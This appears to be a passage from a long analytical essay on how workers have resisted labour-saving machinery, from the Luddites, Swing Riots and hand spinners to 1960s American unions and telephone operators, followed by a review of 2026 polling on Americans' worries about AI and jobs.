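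The pay guarantee was not needed during this first agreement, because trade grew and later the Vietnam War brought more cargo. The deal therefore looks easier than it would have been in a slump. The guarantee also did not cover partly registered men or casual workers, who would have lost hours first. When shipping containers spread, the longshoremen still struck for a total of more than four months in 1971 and 1972, partly over who would load and unload them.

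### Firemen, printers and flight engineers

The railroad firemen had less to bargain with. Their job had been to feed the boiler on a steam locomotive, and diesel engines had no boiler. The union said that a second person in the cab made trains safer, while the railroads said they were paying men to do nothing. A presidential commission sided largely with the railroads in 1962. In August 1963, Congress forbade a threatened national strike and imposed compulsory arbitration, which it had never done before in peacetime.

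The arbitrators allowed the railroads to cut about 90% of the firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines, but not all at once. Firemen with at least ten years' service could generally keep their jobs until they retired or left. Those with less could be moved to other work, and the newest could be dismissed with severance pay. The firemen had enough power to alarm Congress, which got the older men some protection, but Congress also responded to the strike threat by barring the strike.

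New York printers struck against the city's newspapers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963. They wanted better pay, shorter hours and limits on computerized typesetting, and they won some of each. Akst writes that the strike hastened the end of four of the city's seven papers. Those papers were also losing readers and advertisers to television and the suburbs, so the printers don't deserve all the blame.

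The argument continued after the strike. By 1965, according to Bell, publishers were willing to let printing jobs disappear only as the people in them left, but the union insisted on keeping the number of jobs permanently. That demand would constrain the technology, since a publisher has little reason to buy a typesetting computer if it must still employ the same number of typesetters. The printers at *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* gave up the demand in 1974, when they accepted automation in exchange for lifetime job guarantees.

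Airlines had a similar dispute over the size of cockpit crews. In *The President's News Conference* of June 14, 1962, Kennedy criticized the flight engineers' union for threatening to strike against three airlines after a government commission recommended cutting jet crews from four to three. "No one has questioned either the wisdom or the necessity of that recommendation," he said, despite the strike threat.

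These unions delayed job losses or won compensation for them, which mattered a great deal to a man of 55. None of them kept the old way of working in the long run. They had bargaining power for the time being because ships, trains and newspapers lose money every day they are idle. An office clerk or a worker in a small factory had no such power. Dissent's *Automation* also warned that companies were building their new plants away from the areas where unions were strong, where a contract at the old plant gave workers no protection.

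### The people outside the contracts

The contracts mostly protected people who already had jobs. When an employer shrinks its workforce by not replacing retirees, nobody is fired, but the next generation cannot get those jobs. Attrition is a very effective way to avoid protest, whether or not it is fair, because the people who would have been hired ten years later don't know who they are and have no union to complain to.

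Black workers fared particularly badly. The National Commission noted that some unions admitted hardly any Black members, which kept Black workers out of apprenticeships and many skilled jobs. They were therefore less likely to have the seniority that the union contracts rewarded. In 1964 unemployment among nonwhite workers was 9.8%, about twice the white rate.

The largest displacement of the period was on farms, where there were few unions. The number of farm owners and workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, as machines such as the cotton picker replaced hand labor. Many Black Southerners left for the cities. In Hirschman's terms this was exit, though it was hardly a free choice. The commission wrote that too many people had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

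Riots broke out in several of those cities, including Los Angeles in 1965 and Detroit in 1967. Lack of work was one grievance among many, along with police violence, bad housing and discrimination. Rioters attacked stores and fought the police, but did not target cotton-picking machines or computers. So the United States did have revolts in the 1960s, and some of the rioters, or their parents, had lost their livelihoods to machines. But by then those machines were often hundreds of miles away, and the rioters had more immediate things to be angry about.

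### What workers thought

The little polling evidence there is suggests that the public did not panic about automation in the 1960s. When the pollster Louis Harris asked Americans in 1965 whether they felt threatened by automation at work, only 8% said yes and more than three in four said it would make no difference, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. Historians nevertheless often describe the mood of these years as panic. In *Confronting Automation*, McGee writes of an "automation panic" that gripped both the press and the public.

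Unemployment had been falling for some time by then, and people might have given gloomier answers in the spring of 1961. They could also have thought automation was a national problem without expecting it to affect their own jobs. GovAI's *Trend across time* notes that survey questions about automation at work date back to the 1950s. But the first long series began only in 1983, so we cannot trace how worry changed during the scare.

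Even 8% could be a lot of people. If the figure applied to the labor force of about 74 million, it would mean some six million workers. Spread across the country, they would have had trouble acting together. But a few thousand of them on the docks or in the composing rooms of New York could stop work on the same day, and they would barely have shown up in a national poll.

Harris asked people how they felt about automation. The interviews Eva Mueller organized in 1967 with a cross-section of the American labor force were much more useful because they asked what had happened to workers. *Technological Advance in an Expanding Economy, 1967* (Mueller 1984) covered their experience of new machines, including changes in their income, promotions and spells of unemployment, whether they liked the work better, and what training they needed. But a survey of the labor force leaves out anyone who has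 given up looking for work, and the Triple Revolution committee had been most worried about those people.

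## Which conditions turned anxiety into organized resistance?

Far more people have worried about machines, or lost work to them, than have acted against them. Nearly three-quarters of the English parishes where Caprettini and Voth found a threshing machine had no riot between 1830 and 1832. A grievance alone therefore can't explain who organizes. Drawing on research on social movements, *Why do we need social singularity?* says people also need ideas that justify acting, an organization with resources, and a political opening. This is sensible but too general to test. Accounts of the Luddites, the Swing Riots and the 1960s scare suggest nine more specific conditions.

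### Nine conditions compared

In the table, "yes" means the condition was present and people acted as expected. Support is "statistical" where researchers compared many places or weeks, and "narrative" where it comes only from accounts of what happened.

| Condition | What one would expect | Luddites | Swing Riots | 1960s | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, local loss of work | More resistance where many neighbors lose work together | Partly: Lancashire still had few power looms | Yes for local loss, no for speed | Partly: docks and print shops resisted, cotton farms did not | Statistical for local loss in Swing |
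| Lack of other work | Less resistance where people can leave | Yes: trade had slumped | Partly: machines mattered less near factory towns | No: several big disputes came during a recovery | Suggestive statistics for Swing |
| Removal of a right or protection | More resistance from groups that had one | Yes for knitters and croppers | Partly: many laborers had lost common land | Yes: longshoremen had work rules to defend | Mostly narrative |
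| Closed legal channels | Violence in place of bargaining | Mostly, though knitters also negotiated | Partly: unions were legal, but few laborers could vote | Yes: open channels led to strikes and contracts | Narrative |
| An existing organization | More resistance, and sooner | Yes, above all in skilled trades | Yes: local activists helped | Yes: unions led it | Statistical for Swing |
| A visible target within reach | Attacks on whatever people can get at | Yes: many frames stood in cottages | Partly: most incidents were not attacks on machines | No: unions stopped work instead | Narrative |
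| A simultaneous shock | Resistance starts in hard times | Yes: war and a bad harvest | Yes: bad harvest and wet weather | Partly: a recession raised anxiety more than resistance | Narrative |
| Allies, or division among elites | More resistance where authorities hesitate | No: Parliament was heavily against them | Yes, at first | Partly: allies offered compensation | Mostly narrative |
| News of success nearby | Resistance spreads from place to place | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Statistical for Swing |

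### Losing work with nowhere to go

Caprettini and Voth's soil test supports the view that local loss of work played a role in the unrest, but it provides less evidence on whether the speed of that loss mattered. They contrast the rapid loss of threshing work with more gradual modern changes, such as the replacement of telephone operators. However, threshing machines had been spreading for thirty years by 1830, while an American telephone exchange could switch to dial service in a few minutes.

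The total amount of work lost is an even worse predictor of organized resistance. Lancashire crowds attacked power looms in 1812, when there was only about one such loom for every 90 handloom weavers. Between 1947 and 1964, the number of owners and workers on American farms fell by 3.4 million, but no movement formed against the mechanical cotton picker.

Bargaining power often seems to have mattered more than desperation. Horn notes that industrial protest in Britain tended to occur in the upswing of a boom. In the United States, New York's printers struck, and the railroad firemen threatened to, while the economy was recovering from a recession. A strong economy makes workers who stay in their jobs harder to replace. But it also makes it easier for unhappy workers to find other jobs, which should make them less likely to fight, and the weaker link between threshing machines and riots near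 manufacturing towns fits this idea.

Machine breaking seems to have been more common in bad years. The Luddites began in a trade slump and the Swing laborers after a failed harvest. In 1816, another year of high food prices, laborers in East Anglia attacked threshing machines during what Griffin calls the Bread or Blood riots. A simultaneous economic shock may help explain when people break machines, though not when they strike over them. But the evidence is only a few cases, and hard years were common enough that some would have coincided with machine breaking by chance.

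### The hand spinners

The biggest losses do not always produce the biggest revolts, as the case of the hand spinners shows. Around 1770, spinning yarn on a wheel employed about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, nearly all of them women and children. That was almost three times the number of handloom weavers in 1820. By the 1830s, factories had taken over the work entirely.

Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* uses more than 200 written sources to trace what happened to the spinners, because there were no unemployment statistics. The most useful source was a survey for the Poor Law report of 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Some blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The new factories did not make up for the loss, since in 1851 they directly employed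 less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

Hand spinners and their families sometimes protested the loss of their work. Workers destroyed some spinning machines in the 1770s, and Horn cites the historian Maxine Berg's view that the displacement of women was a crucial source of hostility to machinery in that decade. A 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines, which Schneider thinks may be the first proposal for an automation tax. But no lasting movement emerged on anything like the scale of the loss.

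Hand spinners found it hard to organize resistance partly because of how their work was arranged. Humphries and Schneider, in *Stranded spinsters*, compare it to a modern zero-hours contract, because a woman spinning at home had work only when a local dealer supplied her with fiber. She could lose her living without a dismissal or a clear date, and her neighbor might lose hers a year later. Many spinners also did farm work in season, so few had a single occupation to defend. *Spinning the industrial revolution*, a study of their wages and output, found that spinning was poorly paid long before the machines arrived, which would have made it hard to build up a strike fund. The mill that took a spinner's work could also be in another county, too far away for her to reach.

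The weaving boom had absorbed many cotton spinners, but it did little to help women in southern villages who lost their wool-spinning work a generation later.

Women spinners in the French city of Troyes were much more successful. In 1791 hundreds of them gathered to protest against spinning jennies, which let one person spin many threads at once, and they stopped the machines from going into use. They did much the same work as British spinners, but the machines were in their own city. Local officials also had good reason to be nervous, because two years earlier a crowd had murdered the mayor, partly for favoring machines. One city can't settle which conditions mattered. British spinners may also have protested more than we know. Schneider points out that women's work left fewer documents than men's, and the same may be true of their protests.

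### The telephone operators

American telephone operators lost their jobs much more suddenly than the spinners, and they had recently won a strike. In April 1919 operators walked out across New England, and the telephone company agreed to their demands in less than a week, according to the history site Mass Moments. Yet there was little organized resistance when AT&T began replacing operators with dial switches.

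Feigenbaum and Gross mention in a footnote one likely reason telephone operators did not strike over automation. In the early 1920s, as automation was starting, company unions replaced the operators' independent ones. A union that depends on the employer is unlikely to organize a strike against the employer's main investment. Cities where operators had unionized by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar cities to have dial service by 1940, so there is no sign that earlier organizing deterred the company.

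Many operators also did not stay long. AT&T memos put turnover at up to 40% a year, and a city usually needed two to three years to prepare for dial service. At that rate, if every operator was equally likely to leave, only 36% of those working when preparations began would still have been there two years later. A woman who expected to leave soon had little reason to risk a dispute over automation, especially if she could find office work. The women who wanted a career as operators did suffer.

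Operators in different places also lost their jobs at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Nationally, the telephone industry employed about 182,000 operators in 1930, up from 135,000 in 1920, although almost a third of Bell telephones already had dial service. An operator in a city with manual switchboards could reasonably think her occupation was still growing.

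Later telephone workers resisted more. *Resistance in the Digital Workplace*, a dissertation on call centers at AT&T and Bell Atlantic from 1965 to 2005, describes how a mostly female workforce and its union fought for secure and humane jobs as the work became automated. The lack of an independent union therefore better explains the quiet of the 1920s than the industry or the fact that most operators were women, although labor law and women's careers had changed a great deal in the meantime. Racial division may have mattered too. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, and the historian Nancy Hewitt praises Green's *Race on the Line* for describing how racism and affirmative action could both minimize resistance to automation.

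### The collective action problem

Spinners and operators both faced a collective action problem, in which a group may gain from acting together even though each member would do better to stay at home and let the others act.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that getting rid of a village's threshing machine would be worth £4 a winter to each of 30 laborers, or £120 in total. A laborer who stays home still gets his £4 if the others succeed. If his help would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, joining them is worth 2% of £4 to him, or less than two shillings, and he risks transportation to Australia by taking part.

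More generally, a self-interested person joins only if

p × B + S > C

where:

- p is how much that person adds to the chance of success
- B is what the person gains if the group succeeds
- S is any private benefit of joining, such as the respect of neighbors or avoiding a penalty for staying away
- C is the expected cost, including the chance of punishment.

In a large group, one person is very unlikely to change the outcome, so even a large shared gain from successful resistance has little effect on whether that person joins. People who ask whether machines will cause a revolt are usually thinking about that gain, but the decision depends mostly on the personal rewards and penalties for joining or staying out, and on the losses and risks of joining. A union can penalize strikebreakers by expelling them, and it can reduce strikers' losses by paying them during the strike. News of a successful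 riot nearby also makes joining seem less risky, because it suggests that the magistrates are lenient or the soldiers far away.

Aidt and colleagues studied how the Swing laborers overcame this problem. Their results mostly fit the formula, since local activists helped riots spread, and arson spread more easily than actions that needed a crowd. How far news travels may have changed since then. According to King's College London's *Personal and trade networks key in spread of unrest*, transport and mass media mattered less in 1830 than in later unrest.

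Dense population may also have helped. Caprettini and Voth estimate that a parish with twice the population density of another had about 0.07 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31. They take this as a sign that numbers helped people organize, but a denser parish could also have had more potential rioters.

The formula is better for comparing groups than for explaining individual decisions. People also join out of anger or loyalty, and a defender of the theory can count those feelings as part of S.

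### Why the biggest losers often stay quiet

The people who organize are often not the ones who lose most, partly because those who still have jobs can put pressure on employers by refusing to work. Longshoremen could leave a ship sitting in port, but farmworkers lost that leverage over picking once their employer had bought a mechanical cotton picker. The best time to bargain is therefore before the loss, when the people affected may still be fairly well off.

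Transformer argues that the Luddites were mainly skilled workers who had served long apprenticeships and thought they were owed a living. They complained more loudly than unskilled workers, who were used to hardship. This is a fair description of the croppers, though they stood to lose their whole trade to the machines.

Medieval craft guilds are an older example of relatively privileged workers resisting new technology. Campanella's *Managing the AI Backlash* describes how guilds used their monopoly profits to reward political elites, and how local rulers often passed laws against innovations when guilds asked for them. In fifteenth-century Cologne, the masters of the linen-twisters' guild banned horse-powered twisting wheels. Campanella also says scribes' guilds kept the printing press from wide use until the eighteenth century, which is hard to believe, since printed works had helped spread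 the Reformation two centuries earlier. Guild members already knew one another and had friends in power, so they could act much more easily than home spinners could.

The Swing laborers are the main exception. They were among the poorest workers in England and had no unions, but they took part in far more incidents than the Luddites. They lived in the same villages, lost work in the same months and could walk to the farms they wanted to attack. People can organize without much money if they live close enough together, though usually not for long.

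### Old rights and closed channels

Losing a right gives people a shared complaint and a reason to think they are justified. This fits the knitters, the croppers and the longshoremen, whose work rules the employers eventually bought out. It fits the Lancashire weavers less well because they had no comparable protection. In the Swing Riots of 1830, the closest equivalent was access to common land, and machines were more strongly linked to riots where landowners had enclosed a lot of it. However, the effect of losing a right is hard to separate from the effect of organization, because trades with legal protections often had societies to defend them.

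Workers' lack of legal ways to press their demands explains the form of their resistance better than the amount. The Luddites broke frames when they could not legally strike, while American unions had the right to strike and signed contracts. But most hand spinners did not resist, though they also had no vote or legal union. Farm laborers rioted in 1830 even though Parliament had already repealed the ban on unions.

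The Swing Riots spread more easily into parishes that had recently petitioned Parliament, which fits poorly with the idea that people riot because they have no lawful alternative. Perhaps the petitioners had become frustrated, but it seems more likely that people who could collect signatures could also gather a crowd.

Having a target within reach also affects how people resist more than whether they resist. Swing laborers with no threshing machine nearby could burn a hayrick instead, and American unions did not need to break anything because they could pressure employers by striking.

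### England and France

If hesitant or divided authorities make resistance more likely, there should be more of it when a government loses control, as France's did in 1789. According to Horn, French workers had broken machines much less often than English workers during the eighteenth century. This began to change in the late 1780s, before royal authority collapsed.

On July 14, the day that crowds in Paris took the Bastille, 200 to 300 woolen workers from the town of Darnetal marched to nearby Rouen. They broke through royal troops guarding the bridges and destroyed textile machines in the suburb of Saint-Sever. By the end of the unrest that autumn, crowds in the area had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies. Only about 30% of those arrested for machine breaking worked in textiles, and the largest single occupational group was farm laborers, at 15%. Many of the attackers were therefore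 not protecting their own jobs.

In Saint-Étienne, a metalworking town near Lyon, Jacques Sauvade had spent six years developing machines to make tableware and other metal goods. Fork makers gathered outside his workshop on September 1, so he promised to delay the project and gave the mayor two essential parts for safekeeping. By morning the parts had disappeared, and a crowd burned down the workshop before troops arrived. Sauvade claimed that some of the town's leading merchants had approved of the attack because his machines threatened their business. In Troyes, the authorities banned mechanized spinning the day after the city's own mayor was murdered, even though the ban would put at least 800 people out of work.

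The British authorities were much more willing than the French to protect machines. The government built 155 barracks in industrial districts between 1792 and 1815, and Parliament passed more than 60 acts against collective action by workers between 1793 and 1820. Horn thinks this support allowed British manufacturers to keep mechanizing while French ones held back. He compares Sauvade with James Hargreaves, the inventor of the spinning jenny. Sauvade moved his fork making to eastern France, where workers accepted the machines. After crowds destroyed his jennies in the late 1760s, Hargreaves moved to Nottinghamshire, which had a reputation for machine breaking. But he moved more than twenty years before the government started building the barracks, so they can't have given him the confidence to go there.

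The comparison has other problems too. The French state was willing to use force. When a crowd sacked the Réveillon workshops in Paris in April 1789, the military crackdown killed up to 900 people. By comparison, Horn cites a count of 748 people killed by British soldiers and courts in more than twenty major riots between 1736 and 1848. That summer, the French authorities lost the ability to protect workshops reliably. But food was also short and a revolution was under way, so it is hard to say how much weak policing contributed to the machine breaking.

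Repression doesn't explain why Luddism began, either, because the 12,000 soldiers arrived after the attacks had started. It may better explain why resistance ends. Machine breaking almost disappeared in France after 1791, and a small revival between 1816 and 1821 destroyed only two machines. Horn attributes the decline partly to Napoleon's firm rule and partly to workers finding other tactics that often worked better.

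Historians disagree about how much the attacks of 1789 held back French industry. Horn believes that fear of crowds led most textile manufacturers to put off mechanizing for about a decade, and that this helped Britain get a generation ahead. Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel thought workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle. The decisions in Troyes support Horn, but war, smuggling and shortages of raw materials and skilled workers also hurt French manufacturers. Horn nevertheless thinks the Revolution's effect on French economic development was positive, according to *The Path Not Taken* (2012), a review of his book of the same name.

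### Were machines only the occasion?

Hobsbawm thought most machine breaking was a form of bargaining. If he was right, the underlying disputes were often about wages and power rather than the machines themselves. Griffin similarly writes that the protesters tended to challenge machinery's effects on labor and society, not innovation itself.

In 1779 a crowd near Blackburn destroyed every jenny with more than 24 spindles but spared the smaller ones, which a family could use at home. The crowd may have objected to the factory system rather than to spinning by machine, or it may have targeted the larger jennies because they replaced more hand labor.

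To separate the two explanations, we would need cases in which wages changed but machinery did not, or the other way around. If wage cuts caused the attacks and machines were only the occasion, employers who cut wages without buying machines should have been attacked as often as those who bought them, and a raise should have ended the attacks even if the machines stayed. If machines were the cause, the attacks should have continued after a raise, and machine owners who paid full wages should also have been targets. For the Luddites, the ideal evidence would be a list of every workshop in a district, with its type of frames, the wages it paid and whether it was attacked.

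The available evidence suggests that the conditions behind organized resistance varied by region, with wages mattering more to the Midlands knitters and machines more to the Yorkshire croppers.

The soil test can't show what the Swing rioters were thinking. A laborer who lost his winter threshing to a machine was also in a weaker position to ask for a raise, so machines could have caused many riots that were mainly about pay.

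### Which conditions have the most support?

This ranking runs from the best-supported condition to the least supported, based on both the quality of the evidence and how many of the cases fit. The top three are close.

1. **An existing organization.** It fits all three episodes and helps explain why the spinners and operators did so little. The Swing statistics support it too, although petitions are a rough measure of organization.
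2. **News of success nearby.** The week-by-week data on Swing are very good evidence that riots spread locally, but they cover only one episode and don't explain how the first riot began.
3. **Local loss of work.** The soil test supports a causal link in 1830. The telephone operators show that a sudden local loss is not enough by itself.
4. **Lack of other work.** There is suggestive statistical evidence from Swing, and the operators fit. The spinners show that people with few alternatives may still not organize.
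5. **Allies, or division among elites.** France in 1789 and the lenient early response to Swing support this, but the Luddites organized with few powerful allies.
6. **A simultaneous shock.** This fits the timing of machine breaking in Britain and France, but not of the American strikes.
7. **Removal of a right or protection.** It fits the skilled trades, where its effect is hard to separate from that of organization.
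8. **Closed legal channels.** These help explain why people turned to violence, but many people without legal channels did nothing.
9. **A visible target within reach.** This mostly affects whether people break machines or resist in some other way.

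## How worried are people about AI and jobs, and does it match what has happened?

In 2026, pollsters have asked Americans about AI almost every month. The results can look contradictory because the polls measure different things. Some measure whether people fear for their own jobs, some measure what they expect to happen to jobs in general, and some measure salience, or how high the issue ranks with voters. For example, a worker can feel secure in their own job and still expect AI to do serious damage to the job market.

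### Fear for one's own job

Gallup has the best figures on personal fear. It asks Americans with jobs whether they worry about several things "happening to you, personally, in the near future", including "that your job will become obsolete because of technology". In August 2026, 27% said they were worried about this, seven points more than a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

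The question doesn't mention AI, so a cashier who fears self-checkout counts the same as a translator who fears chatbots. Some fears are about both machinery and AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults, according to a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), and only those with jobs answered this question. In Gallup's *Work and Education* (2023), an earlier sample of 1,014 adults included 491 workers, with a margin of error of up to five points. Two samples of that size could differ by about six points through chance alone.

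Younger workers are more worried. In Gallup's 2026 poll, according to Sputnik, 34% of people aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with 19% of those 45 and over. Worry also rose among workers with and without a college degree, according to Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report on the same poll.

In 2026, slightly more workers worried about their job becoming obsolete than about being laid off, which 24% feared. In 2017, 13% worried about obsolescence and 19% about a layoff. The 2026 result is odd, because if technology made someone's job obsolete in the near future, a layoff would be the obvious result. The difference is small enough to be chance. But some workers may expect their employer to move them to other work, or may mean that their skills will be worth less, which is also displacement.

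### What people expect for everyone else

Americans are much gloomier about jobs in general. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States and 21% thought it helped (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). The polling company CivicScience got a similar result in October from an online survey of more than 7,300 adults. Its score for whether AI would create more jobs, calculated as the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones, was −30.4 (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). The same subtraction gives −35 for the Fox poll.

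The two polls gave different results on the economy as a whole. CivicScience found a balance of +10 on whether AI would lead to faster economic growth, while Fox found −15 on whether it helped or hurt the national economy. Opinion could have improved between April and October, but the difference in wording seems a more likely explanation. People can believe that AI will raise output and still think it is bad for the economy if they expect other people to get the money.

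The growth and jobs questions are both about the whole country, so the gap between their results is not between what AI will do collectively and what it will do to individuals, as Berkowitz describes it. Gallup's 27% is the better measure of what people expect for themselves, and it is about half the share of voters in Fox's poll who thought AI hurt job creation.

These views can be consistent. If one worker in ten lost a job to AI, everyone could correctly say that it hurt employment, and nine in ten could still correctly feel safe. People may also be too optimistic about their own prospects. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations, because pollsters don't ask how many jobs people expect to disappear.

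Several well-known polls are even broader and less informative about work. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern among young adults has kept climbing and that worry over job loss is also growing. But the national figure was also 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. Nearly all of the increase came in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If young adults have become more concerned since 2023, older adults' concern has probably leveled off or fallen a little.

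In late September, the polling center AP-NORC found that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly". In a YouGov poll of 1,401 registered voters for *The Economist* that month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026).

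People may give these answers because they are worried about privacy, schools or people losing control of AI, so the answers are poor evidence about jobs. Personal fear also seems less partisan. In a 2023 Gallup survey, 21% of both Republican and Democratic workers were worried about becoming obsolete. Only about 120 workers from each party answered, and views may have become more partisan since.

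### How much it matters to voters

In 2026 polls, the share of people who named AI as an important issue ranged from 1% to more than half, mostly because pollsters asked in different ways. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) and Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) made voters choose between issues. AP-NORC and Gallup, whose October results EconoTimes reported, let people call many issues important. CBS News asked voters specifically about data centers in its exit polls, as described in its *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

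| Poll | What it measured | Result for AI | Result for another issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | The issue Congress should make its top priority | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| Puck, July | The most important issue facing the country | 2%, or 4% with second choices | Cost of living, 29%, or 45% with second choices |
| AP-NORC, October | Issues among the most important to people's vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |
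| Gallup, October | Issues extremely important to people's vote for Congress | 30%, for data center construction | The situation in Iran, 47% |
| CBS News, November | Whether data centers were a major factor in people's vote | More than half | Not the most crucial issue |

People readily call an issue important when they don't have to choose it over another. The five results that EconoTimes reported from AP-NORC add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of the five issues. Forced-choice questions are more useful to a candidate who wants to know whether AI could outweigh grocery prices, and AI does very badly on them. But they understate the issue's importance because they miss everyone who ranks it third.

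Some worry about AI may also be counted under the economy. Puck offered "jobs and the economy" as a separate option, which 9% chose first, and a voter afraid of losing a job to AI could reasonably have picked it. But the economy was the top issue in American elections long before chatbots, so most of its lead must have other causes. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters told Pew in early October that the economy was very important to their vote.

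The election surveys show the same pattern. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

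The CBS News figure, an apparent exception, is about data centers, which people can oppose because of electricity bills, noise or lost farmland. Those who opposed a data center in their community mostly voted for Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but still overwhelmingly voted for Republican candidates, so many voters felt strongly about data centers without changing sides over them. The figure is very little evidence of how many people were voting on jobs.

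### The longest comparison over time

The closest thing to a long record of whether people have become more worried about automation began in 1983, when the U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) started asking people whether they agreed that "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". The NSF asked this in eight surveys, the last in 2003. In 2018 GovAI repeated the question, replacing "computers and factory automation" with "automation and AI".

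Agreement was 12 points lower in 2018 than in 2003, but the share answering "don't know" was 18 points higher, so disagreement must have fallen by about six points. Americans had become less optimistic about automation and much less sure about it, but no more of them predicted a net loss of jobs.

Even this is hard to interpret, because the question and the survey method also changed. "Automation and AI" could affect many more kinds of work than factory machines, so people may have found the new question harder to answer. The NSF interviewed people by telephone, while GovAI surveyed them online. Some research suggests that people choose "don't know" more often online, though other studies found no effect. If the change in method produced most of the extra "don't know" answers, opinion may have changed little.

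The original question gave no date, so people might have had different periods in mind. To test whether this mattered, GovAI randomly gave people a version with a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, or with none. The answers did not differ significantly, which is a little surprising, since one might expect people to predict more job losses over a longer period.

Gallup's series on workers' fears is shorter but more consistent. The share worried about obsolescence was 13% in 2017, 15% in 2018, 17% in 2019, 15% in 2021, 22% in 2023, 20% in 2025 and 27% in 2026. The 2017 question said "obsolete or unnecessary", which is slightly broader and should if anything have raised that year's figure, so the change in wording can't easily explain why worry has doubled. The rise has been uneven, though, and the 2026 jump could partly reverse next year, as the 2023 jump did.

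Gallup has asked workers about layoffs since 1997. The share worried about being laid off reached 31% in August 2009 and 27% in the summer of 2020, both times when unemployment was very high. Workers are now about as likely to fear that their jobs will become obsolete as they were to fear a layoff in the first year of the pandemic, even though the economy is much healthier.

The NSF and Gallup figures do not form a single series from 1983 to 2026. The NSF asked all adults about everyone's jobs, while Gallup asks workers about their own, and neither covers 2004 to 2016. The 1965 Harris poll, in which 8% felt threatened by automation at work, used different wording again. Workers have clearly become more worried about their own jobs since 2017, but there is no good way to tell whether they are more worried than in the early 1980s.

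### How wording can move the answers

Campaigners have a reason to make the public look as worried, or as relaxed, as possible. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, published a survey called *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, attacked the survey in *Polling as Propaganda*.

One question about AI made people choose whether the government should help American workers, even if this limited technology companies' profits, or give those companies incentives, even if they went on to "profit while eliminating jobs". Most people chose helping workers. ITIF objects that the question assumes workers can gain only if companies lose. The question also has no good answer for somebody who supports retraining but doesn't want to limit profits, or for somebody who would give companies incentives only if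 they kept their staff.

Blue Rose also described the economy as "already rigged for the elite", and 64% agreed that the elite would use new technology to "further stack the deck". Many of them may have been thinking about the existing economy rather than about AI. The survey then showed people an advertisement claiming that AI would probably eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and measured whether it increased support for Democrats. Campaigns often test advertisements this way, but the results don't show what people thought before they heard this alarming prediction, which ITIF says has no credible basis.

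A question's subject can affect poll results as much as its tone. In the same survey, 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, but 69% thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of playing down the even split and leading with what it calls a science-fiction hypothetical. Neither question was about employment, and a person can be optimistic about AI because of new medicines and still expect it to destroy jobs.

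The critique is right about the leading questions, but it doesn't show how far they moved the answers. That would take an experiment like GovAI's, in which a random half of the sample got a neutral version. The Fox poll is a rough substitute. Fox, which has no reason to help Democrats, asked voters whether AI helped or hurt job creation, and they were more than twice as likely to say it hurt. ITIF itself accepts that the underlying anxiety is real. The public is pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, though loaded wording probably exaggerated how much.

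### What has happened to jobs so far

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). It was 7.1% in May 1961, at the height of the automation scare. Layoffs are also rare. In October, Brown and Rothschild's *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (2026) noted that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 a week for a month, which has seldom happened since the 1960s.

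But employers are hiring very little, and payrolls fell slightly in November. In September, people surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put their chance of finding a new job within three months of losing their current one at only 46%, close to the lowest figure on record. This helps explain a Pew result that Brown and Rothschild report. Of 5,062 adults surveyed around the start of October, 48% were very concerned that people who wanted work couldn't find it, up from 27% in July 2022.

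AI may be adding to that concern, and half of the adults surveyed were very concerned about its role in the economy. But it can't be the only cause, because the largest jump between two of Pew's surveys, from 31% to 40%, came between January and September 2024, when AI systems could do much less unsupervised work than they can now.

The clearest sign of displacement is among people starting their careers. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is "exposed" if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not an employer uses it for them. Companies can open such a gap without firing anyone if they stop hiring beginners.

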